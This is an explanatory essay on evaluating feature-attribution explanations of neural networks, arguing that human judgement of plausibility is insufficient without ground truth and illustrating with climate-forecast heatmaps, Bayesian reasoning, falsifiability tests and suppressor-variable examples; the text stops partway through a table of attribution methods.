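# Why human judgement alone cannot settle the quality of an explanation when no ground truth exists

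## What an explanation of a model is, and what it means to check one

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show why a trained model gave a particular output. An explanation is the information that a method produces for this purpose. The field exists because many of the most accurate models, especially neural networks, are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Scientists use these methods widely. In *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) counted 285 papers that apply them to climate, water, natural hazards and related subjects. For most models, though, nobody has an independent record of the right explanation, so researchers often judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible to them.

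### From ocean map to heatmap

*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) uses the example of a neural network that predicts a region's climate from a world map of sea surface temperatures. Barnes, Toms and colleagues built a small real version in *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020). Their network receives one month's map as 4,050 grid boxes, each holding a number for how far the water is above or below its usual temperature. It predicts whether the air near Seattle will be warmer or colder than normal three months later. The ocean changes slowly enough for its current temperatures to make one outcome more likely. Its best-known influence is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and shifts weather around the world.

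The network has two layers of eight simple units between the map and the answer. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum on if it is positive. A network of this size has about 32,500 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights on grid boxes, and they start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly runs past months through the network, compares each output with the temperature that followed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Barnes and colleagues used 672 months, from 1950 to 2005. The trained model is a fixed formula whose weights anyone can print, but reading them doesn't show which parts of the ocean mattered to a given forecast.

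A feature attribution is meant to fill that gap. It gives each input feature, here each grid box, a number for its contribution to the output, and these numbers can be drawn over the map as a heatmap. A linear model's output is already a sum, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, so box *i* contributes βᵢxᵢ (taking the usual temperature as zero). In a neural network, the effect of warming one box can depend on the temperature of the others, so the output doesn't come already split into one term per box, and each attribution method uses its own rule to split it.

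One common rule multiplies the size of each box's anomaly by the network's sensitivity to that box, |∂f/∂xᵢ| × |xᵢ|. Barnes and colleagues used another, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and works backwards. At each step it divides a unit's score among the units that fed it, in proportion to how far each pushed it upward. Leaving out the constants, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺ ) Rⱼ

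where Rⱼ is the score of unit *j*, aᵢ is the output of unit *i*, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, who introduced the method to geoscience, explain what follows from this rule. The scores on the map add up to the network's output, and evidence against the chosen answer drops out. Their last step, down to the grid boxes themselves, uses a different formula, based on squared weights. These are design decisions. Variants of the method keep the negative evidence and so can colour the map differently for the same network and the same month.

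### What there is to compare with

To check the forecast, we wait three months and compare it with the recorded temperature. On 168 test months from 2006 to 2019, the Seattle network was right 62% of the time, and 82% of the time on the 10% of forecasts with the highest confidence. Those figures don't depend on whether anyone finds the forecasts convincing.

The heatmap, averaged over 63 confident and correct forecasts, was brightest in the El Niño region of the Pacific. Unlike a forecast, it can't be checked against later observations, because they don't show which waters the network used. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) state this difference formally in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. To test a model, one measures the error between its prediction ŷ and the known label y. Testing an explanation ê in the same way would require a true explanation e, which is generally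 missing for neural networks. An independently known right answer against which someone can check an explanation is called ground truth.

It may seem odd to call anything missing when every weight is open to inspection. The arithmetic is indeed all there. What the field lacks is an agreed account of how 4,050 inputs that act jointly should share the credit for one output, and Hedström and colleagues note that researchers have no consensus on what makes an explanation "correct". (The word can also mean two things, true to the model's calculation or true to the ocean.)

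People can always judge an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, whether or not it is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper points to a design in which an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Developers train a second program on explanations that people have written, and it then produces a sentence to explain each of the model's decisions. The sentences may well sound right, since the program learned from people how explanations sound, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model computed.

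Much of the support that researchers offer for explanations is anecdotal, based on a few examples they have inspected by eye. Barnes and colleagues show heatmaps for two single months, plus the average, and observe that the bright regions align with earlier work, citing two papers. One of these, by Toms and colleagues, applied the same explanation technique to temperatures at the same grid point, so it offers weak independent support. Barnes and colleagues also warn that the heatmaps alone do not establish causes.

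The accuracy of a forecast does little to settle whether an explanation of the model is correct. In *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature*, Provenzano, Gastineau and colleagues (2026) predict the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that shapes European winters, from ocean maps of the preceding three months. Their network's predictions correlate at 0.50 with the observed index, against 0.44 for a linear version. Both figures are upper bounds, because the year held out for testing also helped decide when training stopped. To explain the predictions, they averaged heatmaps over nine well-predicted years of each sign and kept only the grid points that were reliably bright. This limits the influence of any one odd year, but it would not detect an error that the explanation method made in the same way every year.

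The heatmap shows a strong influence from the tropical Pacific and the North Atlantic, which the abstract presents as confirming earlier findings. It shows a weak influence from the Indian Ocean, although other recent research gives that ocean a dominant role. That research may overstate the Indian Ocean's role. The network may also never have learned its influence; Provenzano and colleagues suspect that both models missed the winter of 2019/20 because strong Indian Ocean events were too rare in the training data. Or the heatmap may misrepresent what the network computes. A correlation of 0.50 is compatible with all three explanations, and the paper does not resolve the disagreement.

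### Three kinds of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) classified evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real work, a scheme that much of the later literature uses. They complained that evaluation relied largely on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this sense too vague for comparing methods, but did not dismiss it, since explanations are for people and people had found these ones reasonable.

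In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their actual job using the explanation. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors or learn new facts. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. For the Seattle network, researchers might give forecasters the heatmaps and measure whether they get better at spotting forecasts that will fail. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the explanation helps people do what the system was built for.

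Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Participants may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation (forward simulation), or say what would need to change in the input to change the output. Picking the better explanation is a subjective rating, a person's own report of quality. The other two tasks have right and wrong answers, so studies that use them are task-based user studies, which measure what people can do with an explanation.

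The third kind, functionally grounded evaluation (functional evaluation for short), involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features it contains or how much the Seattle forecast changes when the brightest grid boxes are blanked out. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation. They also allow it when a method is immature or when human experiments would be unethical.

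That order of priority follows from their definition of interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", which makes people the final test. Someone who cares most about whether the heatmap is correct about the network has less reason to accept that order, because an explanation can be understandable and still be wrong.

### What researchers do in practice

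Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted the kinds of evidence authors offer. They searched the titles of papers published at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". The search returned 606 papers, and 361 remained after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and work on other subjects. The percentages are based on the 312 of these that introduced a new explanation method.

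| Evidence offered for a new explanation method | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Anecdotal evidence only | 33% |
| Quantitative evaluation | 58% |
| Study with people | 22% |

The last two rows overlap because a paper can report both. Only 23% of the studies with people, about 16 papers in seven years, recruited experts in the relevant field.

The 58% figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is. Nauta and colleagues split explanation quality into twelve properties and recorded which of them each paper measured. Of the roughly 180 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured exactly one property, often the one they call coherence, which is agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. A typical coherence score compares the heatmap with the one people would expect from domain knowledge, so the score is numerical and repeatable, but it measures plausibility.

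Practice improved over the period. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while the share with human studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier counts were worse. Nauta and colleagues cite one in which 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) classified 32 of 50 works as having no standardized evaluation or only an informal one.

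These findings cover papers from computer science conferences up to 2020, and the reviewers did not read appendices, which may contain some evaluations. Climate scientists or biologists may do better or worse at checking their heatmaps. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) still object that many studies rely on small-scale inspection by eye, which risks cherry-picking. But they cite Nauta and colleagues among their sources for this, and their own search gathered publications on evaluation metrics, so they do not provide a newer count of how many studies do this.

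### Why the sciences are a special case

Toms and colleagues started with a well-studied climate pattern to make sure that their methods recovered known facts "before extending into the unknown". They trained a network to tell El Niño months from months of its cold counterpart, La Niña, and it classified every test month correctly. The heatmaps were brightest in the tropical Pacific, where a climatologist would have looked.

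The ground truth is missing here because finding it is the purpose of the work. Toms and colleagues propose that the interpretation of a network, rather than its output, can be the scientific result, and Barnes and colleagues call the regions highlighted in their heatmaps "by far the most important product" of the Seattle study. When someone checks an image classifier, they can at least see what is in the photograph. A climate scientist who already knew which waters drive a region's temperature would have much less reason to train the network.

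Doshi-Velez and Kim make a related point when they list the situations that call for explanations. The first is scientific understanding. They argue that nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is, so the best a scientist can do is ask for explanations and try to convert them into knowledge.

Plausibility is hard to use as a guide to that conversion. A heatmap that matches the textbook is easy to believe but adds little to it. One that contradicts the textbook may be a discovery or a mistake, and experts usually judge plausibility by their prior knowledge, which is what is in dispute. The Indian Ocean result is one such case.

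Researchers are fairly open about this problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) lists gaps between theory and practice in validating data-driven discoveries among the field's open challenges. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, call the explanation of neural-network predictions an important and unresolved problem in the physical sciences. Their method scored highest on three of the four computed measures, but about physical mechanisms they claim only that it can generate candidate hypotheses. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that anyone who goes further and offers a mechanism must also name at least one observation or intervention that would rule it out.

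## The argument that human judgement is not enough

Researchers who distrust approval by eye mostly reason from the same four premises:

1. In the domain under study, nobody knows the right explanation.
2. A person who judges an explanation can therefore only compare it with what they expect.
3. An explanation can match expectations and be wrong, or clash with them and be correct.
4. The people who choose which examples to show usually want the method to work.

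If all four hold, approval alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, meaning true of the model rather than of the world.

Mamalakis and colleagues go through all four steps in one paragraph to explain why they built a test problem with a known answer. Other papers develop one or two of the steps in more detail, and some steps are more secure than others.

### Nobody knows the right explanation

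Huang and colleagues rely on this premise when they decide how to evaluate explanations in Earth system science. They distinguish computed scores, human judgement and anecdotal evidence, but discuss only computed scores. They consider the other two hard to use at present because the field lacks a clear ground truth. Of the 16 case studies they list that compared explanation methods, only one, from finance, used human judges.

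Human judgement of explanations is limited partly because the Earth is hard to observe. In *Opening the Black-Box*, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) review explanations of models trained on remote sensing data, which are measurements taken by satellites and aircraft. They point out that scientists often do not fully understand the systems in these data, such as weather, ecosystems and natural hazards, and can observe them only indirectly and in part. An expert who checks a flood model's heatmap may therefore lack a complete theory and record of the flood.

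The premise would hold even in a domain that was fully understood. Mamalakis and colleagues observe that the standard image collections of computer science also lack a ground truth for attribution. People can see the cat in a photograph, but they have no record of which pixels the network used to recognise it. So although an immature science makes the expert's expectations less reliable, which matters for the later steps, it is not the main reason explanations are hard to check.

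Huang and colleagues use the term "anecdotal evidence" unusually, which affects how to read their verdict. Nauta and colleagues use it to mean showing individual, convincing examples, while Huang and colleagues use it for comparisons with a reference answer, which may come from synthetic data, causal relationships or domain knowledge. They give six of their 16 case studies this label, and at least four of those used synthetic or purpose-built data, including two by Mamalakis and colleagues. The labelling is also inconsistent, because they file another study on synthetic data under computed scores. Nauta and colleagues separate these comparisons, classing those with a constructed answer as tests of correctness and those with domain knowledge as tests of coherence, their word for plausibility.

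Huang and colleagues set aside a category of tests for lack of ground truth. This makes sense for real observations of the Earth, where no constructed answer exists. Taken literally, it would also exclude the few tests in that category that have a ground truth. Huang and colleagues can hardly mean this, since the same section of their review describes data sets with constructed answers as the standard against which to measure explanation methods.

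### A judge can only compare the explanation with expectation

Mamalakis and colleagues describe how scientists without a known answer rely on visual inspection and prior knowledge of the problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of doing this in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Experts can mark the important parts of an input before they see any explanation, or they can rate the explanation afterwards. Marking in advance is better because the experts can't adjust their expectations to fit the explanation, but the comparison still measures agreement with the experts. Dembinsky and colleagues see no reason to assume that a model reasons as people do, so a truthful explanation of a model that behaves strangely will score badly.

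Judging explanations by whether they look right to people can become circular. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, uses the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. People call its explanation correct if the highlighted pixels belong to the animal. If the network relies on something else, a truthful heatmap will look like a mistake, and people may reject it when they could have learned something new about the model from it.

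Haufe and colleagues describe another feedback loop, in which experts may adapt their beliefs to incorrect explanations and then judge later explanations by those beliefs. Something like this could happen in climate science when researchers compare heatmaps made with the same technique, as they did in the Seattle study. If the technique has a systematic bias, each heatmap will make the next look more familiar.

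Expectations about large models may also be poor for the more basic reason that intuition from small systems can fail in large ones, such as neural networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, illustrate this with the bell curve. In a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions, nearly all the points lie in a thin shell far from the centre. People expect them to lie near the centre because most values drawn from a one-dimensional bell curve do. With 4,050 dimensions, the number of inputs to the Seattle network, and a standard deviation of one in each, the shell has a radius of about 64, and almost every point is within two units of it.

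### A match does not show that the explanation is correct

Mamalakis and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a cat, and a heatmap that highlights the ears. The heatmap makes sense to a person because cats have distinctive ears, but it does not prove that the network used them. The network might have relied on the nose, and a heatmap that highlighted the nose would have looked just as sensible.

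Haufe and colleagues write that human judges can make both Type I and Type II errors, which here means approving a wrong explanation and rejecting a correct one. In their example of a wrongful rejection, a model uses a complex pattern in the data that people have not found, and an expert who sees this accurately displayed may reject it as nonsense. In science this is the more serious error, since the unknown pattern is what the scientist was hoping to find. A viewer can also wrongly approve an explanation when the heatmap is accurate about the model, by mistaking a feature that only helps to cancel noise for one that carries information about the outcome.

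Leavitt and Morcos describe a case in which researchers found a single unit in a language network whose activity tracked sentiment, meaning whether a text was positive or negative. Another group then switched the unit off, and the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. This result counts against the appealing explanation that the network depends on that one unit to recognise sentiment, although other units may carry the same information and take over when it is off. Looking at the unit's activity would not have revealed that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it.

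Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish four cases, depending on whether the model relies on sensible features and whether the explanation reports this correctly.

| The model relies on | The explanation is | The heatmap looks | Risk for a viewer who goes by appearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible features | Correct | Sensible | None: trust in both is justified |
| Wrong features | Wrong | Sensible | Trusting a flawed model and a wrong explanation |
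| Sensible features | Wrong | Odd | Losing trust in a sound model |
| Wrong features | Correct | Odd | Dismissing a correct explanation |

The two cases with a sensible heatmap look the same, and so do the two with an odd one. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that a person who relies on plausibility reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four. This is slightly harsh, because someone who sees an odd heatmap may correctly identify whether the model or the explanation is at fault, though only by guessing. The weak Indian Ocean signal in the European winter forecasts is a real example of this problem.

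Good predictions do not resolve the ambiguity either. Haufe and colleagues mention an image classifier that used a watermark, which happened to go with the right answer in the training pictures. The classifier could therefore score well without learning much about the objects. A heatmap that highlighted the watermark would look odd, but it would correctly show what the classifier used.

If anything, the viewer's task is harder than the four cases suggest. In those cases, a wrong explanation of a sound model looks odd and a correct one looks sensible. But the cat's ears show that a wrong explanation can look sensible, and a correct explanation showing the unknown pattern that Haufe and colleagues describe would not. Any of the four combinations can produce a picture that looks sensible or one that looks odd.

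### How much approval is worth

None of this makes approval worthless. Its value depends on how often experts approve correct explanations and how often they approve wrong ones. If *p* is the confidence in an explanation beforehand, *a* the share of correct explanations that experts approve, and *b* the share of wrong ones that they approve, then Bayes' rule gives the confidence after approval:

P(correct | approved) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

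The figures below are invented. They start from even odds, so *p* is 50%.

| Experts | Approve correct explanations | Approve wrong explanations | Confidence after approval | Confidence after rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Undiscerning | 50% | 40% | 56% | 45% |

The strength of an expert's approval as evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. This ratio is 4.5 for the discerning experts, whose approval is useful evidence, and 1.25 for the undiscerning ones, whose approval is barely better than a coin toss. It would take seven independent approvals from undiscerning experts to match one from a discerning expert, and real experts are not independent, because they learned from the same textbooks. Confidence in an explanation also depends on the starting odds. If only one in ten explanations from a method is correct, even a discerning expert's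 approval raises confidence only to 33%.

Nobody knows the real values of *a* and *b* for climate heatmaps. Measuring them would require showing experts explanations already known to be correct or wrong, and the domain has none. Researchers can measure them on artificial problems, but experts may judge those differently. So the first three premises show only that the strength of approval as evidence is unknown. They don't support the usual conclusion that it is weak. It might be as strong as in the first row of the table or weaker than in the second.

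### The examples are not a random sample

The selection of examples is a more direct reason to think that human approval is weak evidence. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe in an ambiguous picture. Relying on a few examples also assumes that they are typical, and Leavitt and Morcos think researchers too rarely check this.

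Authors can choose among many variants and settings of an explanation method, and Haufe and colleagues find that they often give little justification for their choices. Nauta and colleagues quote one group's estimate that simple changes of settings can easily generate thousands of different explanations. Haufe and colleagues also object to the usual practice of designing an algorithm first and then demonstrating it on data sets that the researchers choose. A method may seem to have an ability when it worked only by chance in the cases its authors reported.

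Suppose that a wrong heatmap looks right one time in five. The chance that at least one looks right is about 49% in three independent tries and 89% in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An author could get such a picture in good faith, by trying ten different months or by testing ten settings until the picture "came out clearly".

Selection can undo the advantage of having good judges. The discerning experts in the table approve 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones. If they are shown only the best of ten pictures, a correct method will almost certainly produce at least one that they approve, but so will a wrong method 89% of the time. Their approval then raises confidence that the method is correct from 50% to only 53%, instead of 82%. The experts judge as well as before, and they may not know that the pictures were selected.

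The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. Heatmaps for neighbouring months resemble each other, so ten of them may amount to only two or three independent tries. Selection also does less harm when the selection rule ignores how the heatmaps look. The averaged Seattle heatmap used forecasts that were confident and correct. That rule doesn't directly favour attractive pictures, and it is reasonable for studying what the network does when it works.

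This is the easiest of the four problems to fix. Authors can choose examples at random or show all of them. With the figures above, about nine of ten pictures from a correct method would look right, compared with about two of ten from a wrong method, so few readers would confuse the two sets. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where each example falls in the full range of cases. But random choice does not help when a method produces the same plausible error every time.

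Letting a computer choose the example does not always help either. Leavitt and Morcos describe a method for generating the input that should excite a given unit most. For a unit that responds to random noise, which looks like television static, the method may produce a plain grey square. Although nobody cherry-picked this picture, it is nothing like the inputs that the unit responds to most strongly.

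### Experts know more than the argument allows

Even when nobody knows the full explanation, experts know some constraints that it must satisfy. An oceanographer who can't say which waters drive Seattle's temperature can still tell that something has gone wrong if a heatmap is bright over boxes for which the network received no data, or if it changes completely between two months with nearly identical oceans.

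This is a good objection, and the probabilities support it. Experts who know the constraints approve a smaller share of wrong explanations, and approving few wrong explanations is most of what distinguishes the discerning experts. The objection also suggests that rejection may deserve more weight than approval. A heatmap that breaks a firm constraint is probably wrong, while one that respects every known constraint may be one of many that do, so respecting them doesn't show that it is correct.

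But most of what an oceanographer knows is about the ocean, not the network. Suppose the heatmap is bright in a region too remote to affect Seattle within three months. The explanation method may be wrong, or the network may have learned a coincidence in its 672 months of training data, in which case the heatmap is correct. The oceanographer can see that something is wrong but can't tell whether the fault is in the method or the network.

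Constraints on the network are more decisive. Leavitt and Morcos cite the rule that a feature should receive a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the prediction, and a score of zero if the network's output does not depend on it. A method that breaks this rule is wrong regardless of how the ocean behaves. However, checking the rule requires computation rather than an oceanographer's judgement, and Haufe and colleagues regard such rules as useful sanity checks but not as a definition of correctness. A method can pass them and still distribute scores badly among the features that do matter.

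### Science always works without an answer key

Physicists chose between theories of gravity without a ground truth to check them against, and climatologists do the same with theories of the ocean. One might ask why explanations of a neural network should have to meet a higher standard.

Leavitt and Morcos would judge an explanation of a network by the same standard scientists apply to a theory, which is whether it made predictions that could have failed and did not. They adopt the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. They show how to meet this requirement by improving, in stages, a hypothesis about units in a network that respond to a particular feature, such as curves. The claim that such units are "the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to be falsified. The claim that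 such units exist is falsifiable, but confirming it would tell us little. A better hypothesis predicts that removing the units will reduce the network's accuracy. The best version predicts that, on images containing curves, accuracy will fall in proportion to how strongly the removed units respond to curves. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the information is spread across many units, and specifies which result would favour that rival.

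The Seattle heatmap can also be turned into a prediction that setting the El Niño region to its usual temperature will make the forecasts worse, which is easier to refute than the claim that the tropical Pacific is important. A stronger prediction is that this change will hurt the forecasts more than the same change to any other region of equal size, and most in the months when the heatmap is brightest in the El Niño region. Testing these predictions doesn't require knowing the right heatmap in advance. The network is also far easier to experiment on than the ocean, since anyone with a copy can change its inputs and run it again.

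When people judge a heatmap by eye, often no result would count as a failure. If the literature is divided, some earlier finding will nearly always support what the heatmap shows. For example, if the heatmap for European winters had been bright over the Indian Ocean, it would have matched a different set of earlier findings.

Current research only partly meets the falsifiability standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates hypotheses from causal and mechanistic methods as weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is better than much of the older work. These methods are used to identify the parts of a network that produce its behaviour, often by changing them and observing the result. A claim precise enough to guide the repair of a model would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success. The paper argues that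 current causal methods have structural limitations that hinder such claims.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If the lack of a known answer disqualifies human judgement, it seems to disqualify the alternatives too. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the deletion test, which blanks out the highlighted features and measures the effect, also lacks a ground truth. It can show that one method found more important features than another, but the better method may still have missed the most important ones. Haufe and colleagues add that deletion tests can score a method higher for highlighting features that have no statistical association with the outcome. They favour test problems with known answers, but call them only a partial validation because no artificial problem covers everything that happens in real data.

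The premise about selection also applies to computed scores. Different scores often rank explanation methods differently, and Haufe and colleagues note that developers can make their own method look good by choosing the score that favours it.

This objection holds against Huang and colleagues. They set human judgement aside because there is no clear ground truth, but most of the computed scores they turn to instead have no ground truth either. Of the four properties they recommend measuring, only faithfulness is about correctness. Robustness and stability concern whether the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly, and efficiency is how much computation the explanation takes. A method that returned the same heatmap for every input would do very well on all three. Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar example of an explanation that names the same concept every time, which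 is perfectly consistent but tells us almost nothing.

The argument against relying on human judgement alone does not require computed tests to be infallible. A deletion test makes mistakes, but they do not depend on what the expert hoped to see, and a computer can run the test on every example instead of a few favourable ones. Because computed tests and human judgement tend to fail for different reasons, they provide stronger evidence together than either does alone. The lack of ground truth is therefore a reason not to rely on any single test, computed or human. Human judgement has the further weakness that its errors tend to favour what people already believe.

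### "Not alone" and "not at all"

Most of these authors object to human judgement only when it is the sole test. Haufe and colleagues call it important but insufficient as a "(sole)" validation, and Mamalakis and colleagues say that human perception "alone" is not a solid criterion. Leavitt and Morcos say they do not want to dispense with intuition. They regard it as the source of good hypotheses and would choose an intuitive method over an otherwise equal unintuitive one.

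Leavitt and Morcos even complain that the field does too little research with people. They write that many methods aim to help people understand a model, but few authors run controlled experiments to find out whether the methods succeed. One can call for such experiments and still distrust approval, because performance on a task such as forward simulation does not depend on whether participants like the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly treat studies with people as the gold standard for whether an explanation helps its users, but want computed tests for whether it is faithful to the model.

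Ghidini comes closest to "not at all". The proposal is to define an explanation as a statistical quantity, for example

*I*(*Xⱼ*) = E[ *d*( *s*(*Xⱼ*), *s*(*X̃ⱼ*) ) ]

where *X̃ⱼ* is a disturbed version of feature *Xⱼ*, *s* is some summary of the model's output, and *d* measures the difference between two summaries. The importance of a feature is then the average difference that disturbing it makes. An estimate is wrong if it is too far from the true value of this quantity, and Ghidini argues that no human study is needed to establish that. Whether the explanation is useful to anyone is a separate matter, for which Ghidini accepts that people may have to be involved.

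The definition removes human judgement from the checking, but somebody still has to choose *s*, *d* and how to disturb the feature, and different choices can produce different rankings of the features. Haufe and colleagues also want formal definitions, but they acknowledge that no formal proof can show that a definition captures what people wanted to know. They would therefore have developers work this out with the people who will use the explanations. For the Seattle heatmap, that would mean asking climatologists what they want the colours to mean before checking whether the colours are right.

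## Correct about the model or correct about the world

Climatologists might want a bright El Niño region on the Seattle heatmap to show that the network's forecast depends on the numbers it receives for those grid boxes. Or they might want it to show that the water there is associated with Seattle's temperature three months later, or helps to cause it. An explanation is correct about the model if it gets the first right, and correct about the world if it gets the second right. It can be one without the other even when the model is as accurate as possible.

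### One model, two right answers

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. They explained the model with Shapley values, a game theory rule for sharing a payout among players, where the players are the features and the payout is the model's output. The rule reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages these changes over all orders.

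Computing an expected output requires filling in the features not yet revealed, and there are two common ways to do it. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features. It gave body mass index a score of zero, because the model never received that feature, so changing it can't change the output. The observational version fills in values that tend to accompany the known ones. It gave body mass index some of the credit, because heavier people tend to have larger waists. Zero is correct about the model, but for someone studying mortality the credit isn't obviously a mistake, since body mass index may still be related to death.

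Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did. On real loan records, changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the observational version ranked highest. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a cancer's response to a drug cares little about the model. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, the observational version recovered more of the 40, because their model had used only some genes from each correlated group.

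Scientists are usually in the biologist's position. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) contrast them with auditors, who distrust a model and have facts or legal norms to check it against. Scientists have to trust the model, at least after some auditing, because they aim to learn from it. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that researchers often imply their findings about a model extend to the real world, although most explanation methods were not designed to support that inference.

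Most methods work only from the trained model and an input, so they can at best be correct about the model. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that the usual goals of explanation require knowing what causes what in the process that produced the data, and that current attribution methods cannot provide this knowledge.

### A feature that helps without being informative

Haufe and colleagues show how far apart the two answers can be with a problem small enough to solve by hand, which they call Example A. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model receives two features:

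X₁ = Y + H₁
X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are bell-curve noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. X₁ contains the target plus noise. X₂ contains only noise and is independent of the target, so a model given only X₂ could do no better than a coin toss.

But X₂ is useful to a model that also has X₁, because it carries information about H₁, the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ from X₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)X₂, and the best model subtracts that estimate from X₁, so its weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, s₁ is about 0.894, s₂ about 0.707, and c·s₁/s₂ about 1.01. Scaled so that their squares sum to one, the weights are about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. X₂ is uninformative on its own but gets the larger weight in absolute value. This weight is justified, because adding X₂ raises the model's accuracy from 87% with X₁ alone to 97%.

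A suppressor variable is a feature like X₂, which carries no information about the target but helps a model remove noise from a feature that does. The weight on X₂ depends on the correlation. At c = 0.2, the weights would be 0.97 and −0.25, and accuracy would improve by less than one percentage point.

The larger weight on X₂ is partly a matter of units. X₂ varies less than X₁, so the model has to multiply it by more. If we multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, X₁ scores 0.94 and X₂ scores 0.50, and X₁ always scores higher in this kind of problem. Rescaling therefore removes the most striking part of the result, but it still leaves X₂ with a score well above zero, when someone asking about the target would want a score close to zero.

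In Example B, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is again independent of Y. The best model adds the two features, each with a weight of one, which cancels the noise completely and recovers Y. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 0.4, then X₁ is 0.6 and the output is 1. If X₂ is 5, then X₁ is −4 and the output is still 1. Editing X₂ in the input while leaving X₁ alone changes the output, but changing X₂ in the world does not, because X₁ changes by the opposite amount. Haufe and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning.

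Their everyday example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading that is high for a 30-year-old may be ordinary for a 70-year-old. A good model corrects for this by giving age a weight, even though old and young people get the disease equally often.

### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed a minimum requirement for explanations that people will read as statements about the world. Haufe and colleagues call it the statistical association property. A method has it if

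feature *j* gets a significant non-zero score ⇒ X*ⱼ* and Y are statistically dependent.

A method must highlight only features that are associated with the target, but it need not highlight all of them.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what popular methods do in Example A. The methods below all lack the property. The last column gives their results for the model with weights 0.70 and −0.71.

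| Method | What it measures | Result for X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the feature | −0.71 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | Credit passed backwards through the network | Non-zero, derived from the weight |
| LIME | The feature's weight in a simple model fitted near the input | Proportional to −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient, accumulated on the way from a reference input | −0.71 times the distance from the reference |
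| SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | The feature's share of the output | −0.71 times X₂ in the interventional version; also non-zero in the observational one |
| Partial dependence plot | The average output at each value of the feature | A line with slope −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | The rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 0.51, against 1.91 for X₁ |
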